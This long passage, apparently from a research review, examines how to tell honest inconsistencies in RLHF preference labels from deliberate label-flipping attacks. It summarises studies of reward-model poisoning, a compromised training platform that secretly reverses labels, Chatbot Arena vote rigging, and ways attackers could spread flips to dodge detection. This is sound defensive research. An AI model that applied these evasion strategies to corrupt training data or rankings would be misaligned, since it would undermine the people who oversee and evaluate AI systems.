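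The robot has the shopper's choice right, but the Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options, and the robot includes one that the shopper never considered. Labelling projects can make the same mistake. Suppose labellers would choose a over b two times in three, but a fault hides a in 30 per cent of the comparisons, leaving only b to pick. Then a wins 0.7 × 2/3, or 47 per cent, of the comparisons, and the learner ranks b higher. An attacker would have to flip 60 of 300 labels to have the same effect. Here the labels accurately record what people picked from the answers they could see, but the learner has the wrong list of options.

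Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in small simulated worlds where a robot learned from routes a person demonstrated. The median harm was zero for each type of mistake, because the robot's belief often didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from either set of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Every loss is then matched by an equal gain.

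The harm was much greater when the robot wrongly assumed the person could choose the best route and also left out some options the person did have. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst one for their true values, so the robot learned nearly the opposite of what they wanted. In a separate example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they had to demonstrate a long route through lava. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava.

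The mistake is easy to detect when a person chooses something that the learner's model ruled out. This will rarely happen in preference labelling, because the missing answer is usually one that the learner's model treats as seen. Records of what each labeller's screen displayed would reveal the problem, but the labels alone would not.

### What labellers believe about the system

Labellers may also choose according to what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a labeller who expects the car to make mistakes may reasonably prefer the long one.

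To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but either saved time or took more care. After removing inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each.

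People who had seen the crash favoured careful driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This result is therefore good evidence that beliefs can influence preferences, but not a reliable measure of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

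Honest labels can mislead a learner if the labeller has wrong beliefs about the agent's ability. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal near a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on the belief that it was perfect led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on its true ability. But more accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent made 10 per cent of its moves at random, labels based on the belief that it was perfect led to the better return, 3.11 against 1.47.

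Labellers might become more cautious after watching the system fail. Their labels would then change suddenly and in a consistent direction, much as they would if an attack had just begun. The change should appear when labellers who saw the failure make choices where the system's reliability matters, and be weaker or absent elsewhere.

### Ratings that change with the occasion or the wording

The most direct evidence on annotators of AI systems comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who ask in *Position* whether annotations reflect genuine preferences at all. They examined ratings on 100-point scales from two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' replies during conversations, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

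They looked for cases in which one annotator had rated two very similar prompts or exchanges. They compared the prompts' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

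These rates include many differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the annotator may simply have thought one reply was better. The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful. In at least 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, an annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

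The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs it includes. A robustness check with the same 0.9 cut-off covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and gives a rate of 54.9 per cent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then restricted the PRISM cases to those with an identical prompt, reply and chatbot. This left 44 inconsistent cases, with an average difference of 35 points, and they classified these cases by hand.

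| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

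The researchers observed the differences in scores, but their classifications of the cases are interpretations. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges fell into the first category, which is unsurprising because the researchers used the type of content to decide whether a real preference was plausible. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how often annotators lack a preference, since a person who rated "Hello" consistently might not have had one either.

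Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. Annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, but the results varied between prompts.

| Subject of the prompts | Average harm ratings | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
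| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

For the reactor prompts, the new wording moved the average by 15 points, and one annotator rated the two prompts 100 and 0. For the app prompts, almost as many annotators changed their ratings by a large amount, but the changes cancelled out. Changes that cancel out would look like random noise in pooled data, whereas the reactor prompts could cause a consistent misfit.

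The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. One is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator without technical knowledge could reasonably find the first more alarming. Of the 392 ratings of the non-equivalent pairs, 7.9 per cent were more than 15 points in the wrong direction, but one researcher decided which direction was right.

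### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a project keeps only its more consistent annotators, using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a group by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the type of harm does little to help predict how the annotator will rate a prompt.

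The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the result for a reported 18.6 per cent of prompts. In a more detailed breakdown, the result changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

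The filter therefore has a large effect, but the study doesn't show that it makes the labels more accurate. Prompts of the same type differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator who distinguishes mild ones from serious ones can have a high ratio, while one who rates nearly all of them at the top of the scale will have a low ratio. This could explain part of the strong correlation (r = −0.65) between inconsistency and low harm ratings. In that case, the filter would remove people with lenient but genuine views.

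The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

Neither dataset can give a general error rate for preference labels. The analyses use ratings instead of choices between pairs, and the wording results depend on three pairs of prompts. *PluriHarms* (2026) cautions that its annotators were all based in the United States and rated English prompts without seeing a model's responses. Ghafouri and colleagues' follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants. But the 44 repeated cases show that one person can give the same reply very different scores without any tampering.

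### The pattern that honest context effects should leave

If context causes a misfit, the choices should change when the context changes, and the effect should appear among many otherwise unconnected annotators who saw the same wording, order or set of options. Ghafouri and colleagues' results support this to some extent. Inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted very little of it.

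Suppose 30 labellers each compare a with c ten times. Given the 4:2:1 strengths, a should win 240 of the 300 comparisons, but it wins only 200. The interface also showed a third answer, d, in a random half of the comparisons. If d caused the shortfall, a might win 80 per cent of comparisons without d and 53 per cent with it. That difference is about 5 standard errors, and it should remain after the analyst removes any five labellers.

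Suppose an attacker controls five of the 30 accounts and reverses the eight labels from each that would have favoured *a*. The total for *a* is again 200, but the other 25 labellers still choose *a* in 80 per cent of comparisons, whether or not they saw *d*. Removing the five accounts removes the misfit. Ten labels each are too few to judge most individual labellers, but pooling the labels by context and by account can distinguish these two explanations.

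Order effects should follow position in the same way. Suppose a is expected to beat c 80 per cent of the time without any order bias, but labellers favour whichever answer comes first, which multiplies its odds by 1.5. Then a wins 86 per cent of the time when it comes first and 73 per cent when it comes second. With random order, these average 79 per cent, close to the rate without the bias. If a always came first, it would win 86 per cent, and we could not tell from that pair's labels that position was responsible. Random assignment matters for the other effects too, because an interface that shows d mainly on difficult prompts could make the effect of difficulty look like a context effect.

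Some honest effects will not match the expected pattern. Ratings of the app prompts changed in no common direction, so averaging over annotators would hide the changes. An effect can also be concentrated in one group of connected people, for example if only one office saw a video of the system crashing or used a faulty version of the interface. Five accounts with unusual labels might belong to that office rather than to an attacker.

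An attacker who can edit the stored labels could also imitate a context effect by reversing wins for a only when d was on display and spreading the changes across all 30 labellers. They would need to know what each labeller saw. Someone who controls only a few accounts can't spread the changes as widely because they can't edit the other labellers' answers.

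## Comparing the misfit with the traces of deliberate label flips

Deliberate flips may leave a different pattern from honest context effects, because flips depend on what an attacker wants and which labels the attacker can reach, while context effects depend on what labellers saw. The evidence on flips comes from simulations in which researchers flipped the labels themselves.

### Who can reach the labels

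An outsider who breaks into the database can read every label and reverse only the most useful ones. The 90 flips that tie a with c in the clean 4:2:1 example can involve any mix of labellers, so no account has to look unusual.

Annotators who answer falsely have less choice, because they can corrupt only the questions they are assigned. If the project distributes its questions evenly, a group that always picks c over a needs 37.5 per cent of the accounts to produce the same tie. A large share of the accounts is easier to control when the workforce is small. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that only 70 annotators worked on one open safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6 per cent of it. Four accounts in 70 would reduce a's wins over c from 240 to about 226, a drop of two standard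 errors.

A compromised platform can change labels after the annotators have finished. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) simulated a training service that receives a customer's preference dataset, finds the examples containing hate speech, and reverses their labels before fitting the reward model. About a quarter of the 6,192 preferences contained hate speech. Reversing all of these lowered accuracy on test pairs from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent for one small reward model and from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent for another. Reversing a quarter of them, about 6 per cent of the dataset, lowered accuracy by only 2.1 and 1.0 points. However, the corrupted models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones to a separate set of texts related to hate speech.

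The customer's own copy of the labels would still be unaltered, so no test of that copy could reveal the attack. Customers with data on other topics would also get normal results from the same platform.

### How few flips a targeted attack needs

Wu and colleagues gave their simulated attacker one target option to promote or demote. For promotion, they picked the option that a clean reward model scored lowest, which should be the hardest to promote. The attacker then tried to make the corrupted model score that option at least as high as other options, as often as possible. The table gives the results of the best promotion attack in each setting.

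| Setting | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendations | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher and Walker) | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The chatbot dataset had about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3 per cent is roughly 90 labels. The result comes from a single run because training was expensive. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's limited range of prompts and responses. Many responses were identical or very similar to the target, so flipping labels on comparisons that included them pushed the target's score in the same direction.

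They also trained a language model against the corrupted rewards, this time with a randomly chosen target. Without an attack, the language model gave the target response less than 1 per cent of the time. It did so 93 per cent of the time after the attacker flipped 1 per cent of the labels, and 99 per cent of the time when 5 per cent were flipped. The reward models' overall accuracy fell only slightly, so an analyst who checked only that would probably have missed the attack.

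Existing defences did little to stop the attack. Wu and colleagues tried two methods that remove unusual examples, one that removes the labels that fit an initial model worst, and one, ALIBI, that randomises the data to limit the influence of individual labels. None of the three they could run on the chatbot data had a significant effect, even with only 0.3 per cent of labels flipped. ALIBI did best elsewhere. For product recommendations with 10 per cent of labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to about 60 per cent for promotion and 40 per cent for demotion.

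Removing badly fitting labels fails, probably in part because the model learns the attacker's pattern. If an attacker reverses most of the comparisons involving one kind of response, the remaining honest labels will be the ones that fit badly. Wu and colleagues add that even manual screening can't reliably identify false labels, because labels that look false may express unusual but genuine preferences.

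The shares in the table are not the smallest possible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) theoretically analyses the minimum number of flips needed, and shows that some existing attacks could produce the same reward function with fewer flips.

### Why effective flips resemble one another

A more recent theoretical result helps explain why a small attack should concentrate on similar comparisons. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO for simple models in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. For these models, flipping a label adds a fixed vector to the direction in which training adjusts the weights, whatever the current weights are. An attacker therefore has to find flips whose vectors sum to the required change.

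Let G be the size of that change, B the largest effect of any single flip, and μ the greatest similarity between the effects of any two flips. The similarity ranges from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for parallel ones. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K flips can produce the change exactly if

G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

Suppose the attacker needs a change ten times as large as the biggest effect of one flip. The attack then takes at least 10 flips if μ is 1, 28 if μ is 0.1, and 100 if μ is 0. An attacker with a small flip budget therefore needs flips with similar effects, which usually means comparisons between similar kinds of response. In a particular dataset, an attack with so few flips may not exist.

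In one test on real preference data, Yang and colleagues planted a seven-flip attack among 50 comparisons, and both of their algorithms found all seven flips. Because they had planted the attack, the test doesn't show how often real datasets allow an attack that small.

Yang and colleagues' newest defence removes the pairs whose reversal could have the largest effect, and how well it works depends on which pairs were flipped. They tested it with 48,000 flips among 160,000 labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured how far the resulting model's output probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the flips fell on the pairs with the largest effects, removing those pairs reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose flips to reach a particular target, the distance was 0.130 with the same training but no removal, and removing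 the pairs reduced it only to 0.118.

The defence needs an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards more clean labels than necessary.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Random flips have no target, but they show how much damage ordinary accuracy checks can miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) (not the Junlin Wu who led the 2024 study) randomly reversed between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels on a public dataset's 160,800 training pairs and left its 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion.

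Wu measured accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher, and the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its reward margin halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent.

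The margin falls faster because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. In the 4:2:1 example, randomly flipping 22 per cent of the labels on a versus c reduces a's win rate from 80 to about 67 per cent, which halves the difference between their scores. The model still ranks a above c, so its accuracy on that pair doesn't change.

Accuracy also does not reflect changes that cancel out. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11.3 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1 per cent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have occurred even if Wu had retrained the model without flipping any labels.

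As more labels were flipped, the model relied more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them flipped. At 50 per cent, where the labels carried no information about preferences, the model still tended to rank responses by length.

Wu flipped the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or the 30 per cent with the largest (clear pairs). Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model's rankings changed for 40 per cent of test pairs when close pairs were flipped and 23 per cent when clear pairs were. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. Close pairs also take fewer flips to reverse.

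This makes diagnosis harder, because honest people also disagree most about close pairs. In a separate experiment by Wu, most annotators did not notice when someone swapped their answers, so honest people may not even defend the choices they make.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a clean model. When 50 per cent of the labels were flipped, choosing from more responses did not raise the clean model's scores. The corrupted model's own scores still rose, so rising scores during training are not evidence that the labels are sound.

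Statistical tests against a clean reference were much more sensitive than accuracy. The table gives results for the smaller model. Each single-model test compares one model trained on flipped labels with one trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Single-model tests that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
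| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

A test that used five models trained from different random starting points detected corruption at every level, including 10 per cent. But these tests detect any difference between two sets of labels, so an honest difference of opinion could produce the same result if an analyst used one group's labels as the reference for another's. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the original labels were already noisy, and notes that much larger models might tolerate more flips.

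### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for AI models face a similar threat. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by score. A company could benefit from false votes for its own model, so leaderboard operators have a reason to look for them.

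*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a target model's replies with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In simulations, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 false votes. The attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the target appeared in few comparisons. Entering that many prompts but casting so few votes would leave a conspicuous trace.

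An attacker can avoid this trace by voting on every pair. The fitted scores depend on all the votes, so the target can rise when its rivals lose to other models. In the 4:2:1 example, an attacker who wants c to overtake b can reverse some of b's wins over a, which lowers b's total without changing any label that involves c.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this strategy with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. With 20,000 new votes, the target model rose about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker acted only on comparisons involving the target. The target rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new comparisons.

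Min and colleagues then tried to identify the malicious voters. Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same vote removed 80 per cent of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. A test that compared each user's votes with normal voting caught some other strategies. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, however, the test's detection rate dropped to 20 per cent, while the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect.

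They also discarded votes against any model with a predicted win rate above 70 per cent, but the target still rose six or seven places. In the 4:2:1 example, this filter would delete all 60 honest votes for c over a, so it would distort the clean data without reliably stopping an attacker.

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated attacks on a smaller dataset of 55 models and over 100,000 votes. Adding false votes equal to at most 10 per cent of the dataset raised some models by as many as 20 places. An attacker can also raise a target model's rank without false votes, by writing prompts only in a language that the target handles better than its rivals and voting honestly for the better reply. To simulate this, the researchers added copies of existing votes from the language in which the target ranked highest. Honest speakers of that language would produce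 the same data, and every label would correctly record a preference. The ranking changes because the attacker has altered which comparisons people make, much as adding copies of an answer can alter what a learner infers.

It is unclear whether anyone has carried out such an attack on Chatbot Arena. Its operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists safeguards including bot protection, limits on votes from each internet address and detection of malicious users. Simulated attackers easily evaded some detection methods, so the absence of known attempts is only weak evidence that none occurred.

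### The signature of goal-directed flips

These results suggest that if someone flipped labels for a purpose, the departures from the expected choice rates should mostly help or harm the same target. An attacker who can flip only a few labels has reason to choose similar comparisons, so the departures should cluster by topic. If the attacker had limited access, they should cluster by account or by time. They should not depend on the wording, the order of the answers or what else was on display, unless the attacker deliberately imitated a context effect.

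To check for this pattern, an analyst can subtract the suspected target's expected wins from its actual wins, separately for each topic, account and period. In the previous section's example, five of the 30 accounts choose c in all ten of their comparisons with a, so a has 40 fewer wins than expected. If every honest labeller had an 80 per cent chance of choosing a each time, the chance of a given account choosing c all ten times would be about one in ten million.

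Honest people don't all have the same preferences, however. Suppose 24 of the 30 labellers always prefer a and six always prefer c. Then a wins exactly 240 of the 300 comparisons, as expected, although six accounts never choose it. These six share a view and favour the same response on the same topic, whatever the order or wording. They show most of the signs expected of deliberate flips, although nobody has tampered with their labels. Five more such accounts could belong to attackers, or to honest labellers recruited from a community where that view is common.

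Conversely, an attacker who edits stored labels can make deliberate flips hard to detect. If the attacker spreads 40 flips evenly over the 30 labellers, each labeller loses only one or two of the eight expected wins for a, which is close to ordinary variation. The flips no longer cluster in particular accounts, but a still wins only 200 comparisons, nearly 6 standard errors below the expected 240. Spreading the flips over other pairs can hide this shortfall too, and with enough flips the corrupted data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

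| Trace | Honest source of the same trace | Attacker who avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures favour one target | Labellers who share a view | One who acts through other pairs |
| Clustering by topic | Speakers of one language | One with a large enough budget to spread flips |
| Clustering by account | One office with its own instructions | One who edits stored labels |
| A sudden start | News that the system has failed | One who begins gradually |
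| No link to wording or order | People with settled opinions | One who imitates a context effect |

Accidental corruption can also follow a systematic pattern. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

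The benefit to the target is the hardest trace for an attacker to remove, because without it the attack has failed. But any honest change in a ranking also benefits someone. An analyst who searches all 129 models on a leaderboard for a suspicious rise needs a cut-off of about 3.5 standard errors to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 per cent. If the analyst has reason to suspect one company before looking at the votes, the usual cut-off of 1.96 is enough.

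## Collecting observations that separate the two causes

If the stored labels don't show whether someone tampered with them, an analyst can collect more data. Some checks need only a few dozen new labels, while others need records kept from the start of the project. Each check distinguishes between only some of the possible explanations for a misfit.

### Fresh labels from an independent channel

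An analyst can start by asking new people to compare the same responses, through a channel that the suspected attacker can't reach. If someone created the 2/3 cycle by flipping labels on a versus c in a population with strengths 4:2:1, about 80 of 100 fresh labels on that pair should favour a. If nobody tampered with the labels, about 33 should. With only 20 fresh labels, an analyst who diagnoses an attack when a wins at least 12 will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time under either explanation.

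The analyst has to check all three pairs, because any of them could be the altered one. The table gives the expected wins for the first-named response in 100 fresh labels per pair.

| Source of the stored cycle | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cycle | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| Attack on a versus c | 67 | 67 | 80 |
| Attack on a versus b | 20 | 67 | 33 |
| Attack on b versus c | 67 | 20 | 33 |
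| No preferences, attack on all three pairs | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the attacker reversed labels on a versus b, fresh labels on a versus c will match the old ones. An analyst who relabels only a versus c will wrongly conclude that people choose in a cycle. The last row is the closest to an honest cycle, differing by only 17 labels on each pair. But over all three pairs, 150 of the 300 labels would follow the cycle, compared with 200 in an honest cycle, a gap of about six standard errors.

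The new labellers also need to resemble the old ones. Suppose nobody corrupted the data and the cycle came from three equal groups, with rankings abc, bca and cab. Only the first group prefers a to c. If 80 per cent of the labellers in the new channel happen to come from that group and 10 per cent from each of the others, a will beat c 80 times in 100, as it would after an attack. Checking the other pairs would expose the mistake, because a would beat b 90 times in 100 instead of 67, and so would b against c.

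A change in how people answer can cause a difference too. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides a test of whether two sets of paired comparisons come from the same distribution, with essentially no assumptions about either. An analyst could use it to compare old and new labels without relying on the Bradley-Terry model. On real data, the test detected a difference between the distributions of people's ratings and rankings. It may therefore also find a difference between old labels derived from ratings and new ones collected as direct choices, even if nobody tampered with either set.

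Fresh labels are much less useful for finding flips scattered over a dataset with one label per pair. Participants in Wu's annotator experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with a public dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, so a single disagreement is very weak evidence of a flip. Randomly flipping a tenth of the old labels would lower that agreement by 1.2 percentage points. Even an analyst who knew the original agreement rate exactly would need more than 6,000 fresh labels to detect the drop.

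A few trusted judgements can help when many labellers are unreliable. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider workers who rate items. An unknown share α of the workers rate reliably, and the rest may do anything. A manager, who can also rate a few items, wants to select almost all the good items while letting in at most a share ε of bad ones. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the number of ratings the manager needs doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is proportional to 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items that are good, so halving ε takes four times as many ratings from the manager. The reliable share α affects only how many ratings each worker must give.

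This result is useful for items whose quality the manager can judge for everyone, such as answers with factual errors. It is less useful when honest people disagree about whether accuracy matters more than friendliness, because relying on the manager's ratings would impose one view.

### Asking the same person again

A project can also ask some annotators the same question twice, but how often their answers match can't reveal consistent reversal. A person who picks an option 75 per cent of the time will repeat their answer with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. A person with the same preferences who reverses every answer picks that option 25 per cent of the time, so the probability is again 62.5 per cent. An annotator who has agreed always to pick c will give the same answer both times.

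Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose repeated questions as a way to find careless annotators. They assume that an annotator considers a share η of the questions carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful answers to the same question differ with probability δ/2, the annotator's two answers agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, an always careful annotator agrees with themselves 95 per cent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions does so 86 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues state that they don't assume annotators have bad intentions. No value of η in their model describes someone who reads every question carefully and then answers falsely.

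Honest people can also contradict themselves often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68 per cent of cases. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. We would also expect 68 per cent agreement from the 4:2:1 population on a versus c, whether or not someone had reversed all of that pair's labels.

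Repeating a question doesn't show whether someone who answers inconsistently is torn between two answers or has no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A similar option on a labelling form could help detect an attack on people who have no preferences (the last case in the table above), because many of them would choose it.

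### Changing the order and wording

Fresh labels can also test for context effects if the project varies how it presents the pairs. If the interface always showed c before a, position bias could explain why c won. But the bias would have to multiply the odds of choosing the first answer by eight to lower a's win rate from 80 to 33 per cent.

If new labels were collected with the options shown in random order, this bias would make option a win 97 per cent of the time when it came first and 33 per cent when it came second, an average of 65 per cent. If an attacker had altered the stored labels instead, option a would win 80 per cent of the new comparisons in either position.

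A project can ask fewer questions by reversing the order of the responses when it repeats a pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does this in a study where people rate how similar two responses are, repeating pairs after a substantial delay. If one person's answer changes, the cause could be the new order or ordinary inconsistency. Across many people, though, only an order effect favours one position. The study also includes pairs of identical responses to check that annotators recognise them. In a preference dataset, such pairs would measure position bias directly, because only their positions differ.

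Varying the wording is harder, because a small change can alter a question's meaning, as may have happened with the two prompts about a nuclear reactor. Many widely used datasets also contain neither varied wordings nor repeated items, so the analyst will usually have to collect them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative, but they do not say how many a project needs.

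No consistency check can show that an annotator is judging what the project intended. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same answers on different days, in different orders and under different wordings. An annotator who always favours a sponsor's product would pass the same checks.

### Keeping track of who answered

Account identifiers are easy to record if a project does so from the start, and an analyst can use them to check whether individuals choose in cycles or whether a cycle appears only when their choices are pooled. The table gives the results expected under three of the explanations of the 2/3 cycle if every labeller compares all three pairs twice. The first two columns of figures describe the stored labels, and the last describes a fresh audit.

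| Source of the cycle | Repeats that agree | Rounds that form a cycle | Fresh labels for a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each with a fixed ranking | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| People who follow cyclic preferences two times in three | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| Shared 4:2:1 strengths, random flips on a versus c | 56% | 33% | 80% |

Individual answers identify the three groups, but only fresh labels separate cyclic preferences from the attack.

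Some methods use answers linked to the annotators who gave them to search for dishonest annotators automatically. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that every item has a true label, that honest annotators do better than random guessing, and that their responses are independent of one another given the true label. It allows adversaries to depart from this pattern in any way, but assumes they can't see the honest responses.

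Honest preferences can violate these assumptions. In the three-group population, everyone in a group disagrees with the majority on the same pair. An analyst who treats the majority choice as the true label could therefore mistake an honest group for a coordinated attack.

### Questions with known answers

A project can mix in questions with known answers, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that these should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments with paid annotators, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than a traditional survey check that tells people to give a particular answer.

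It matters that one response is clearly better, because honest people disagree about close pairs. Suppose honest annotators choose the better response 98 per cent of the time. On ten such questions, we would expect an honest annotator to get nearly all right, someone who guesses to get about five, and someone who reverses every answer to get almost none.

The difference is smaller if honest annotators and the expert each choose the better response only 75 per cent of the time. An honest annotator will then agree with the expert on 62.5 per cent of questions, and someone who reverses every answer will agree on 37.5 per cent. Comparison with an expert can therefore detect the reversal that repeating questions cannot, but it takes about 100 questions to do so reliably.

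In their work on repeated questions, Liu and colleagues calculated that using experts to detect careless annotators would take 100 to 500 questions per annotator in three of four preference datasets, where most of the preferences were weak. An honest annotator whose tastes are opposite to the expert's would also agree with the expert less than half the time, so agreement below one half does not prove sabotage.

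An analyst's model of annotators can also hide deliberate reversal. In one version of the golden-question model, Liu and colleagues multiply the difference between two scores by the annotator's commitment, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for full effort. An annotator who reverses every answer would have a commitment of −1, but the closest value the model permits is 0, so an analyst using it will classify a saboteur as someone who guesses. Allowing negative values would avoid this mistake.

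Golden questions are a poor defence against an attacker with a narrow goal, because someone who only wants to promote c can answer every other question honestly and pass. The known answers must also be right. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help choose their golden questions, and honest annotators could fail the check if such a model has learned from corrupted labels.

### How long people take to choose

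Fresh labels can confirm that people honestly choose in a cycle, but not that they have cyclic preferences, because lopsided noise can produce the same choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) showed how response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues) extended this result to preferences that may be cyclic.

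The method uses one person's repeated choices between two options, x and y. For every time limit t, the analyst compares how often the person chose x within that time with how often they chose y. The data reveal a preference for x if

P(x over y) × F_x(t) ≥ P(y over x) × F_y(t) for every t

Here F_x(t) is the share of the person's x choices that took no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the same share for y. The preference is strict if x is ahead for at least one time limit.

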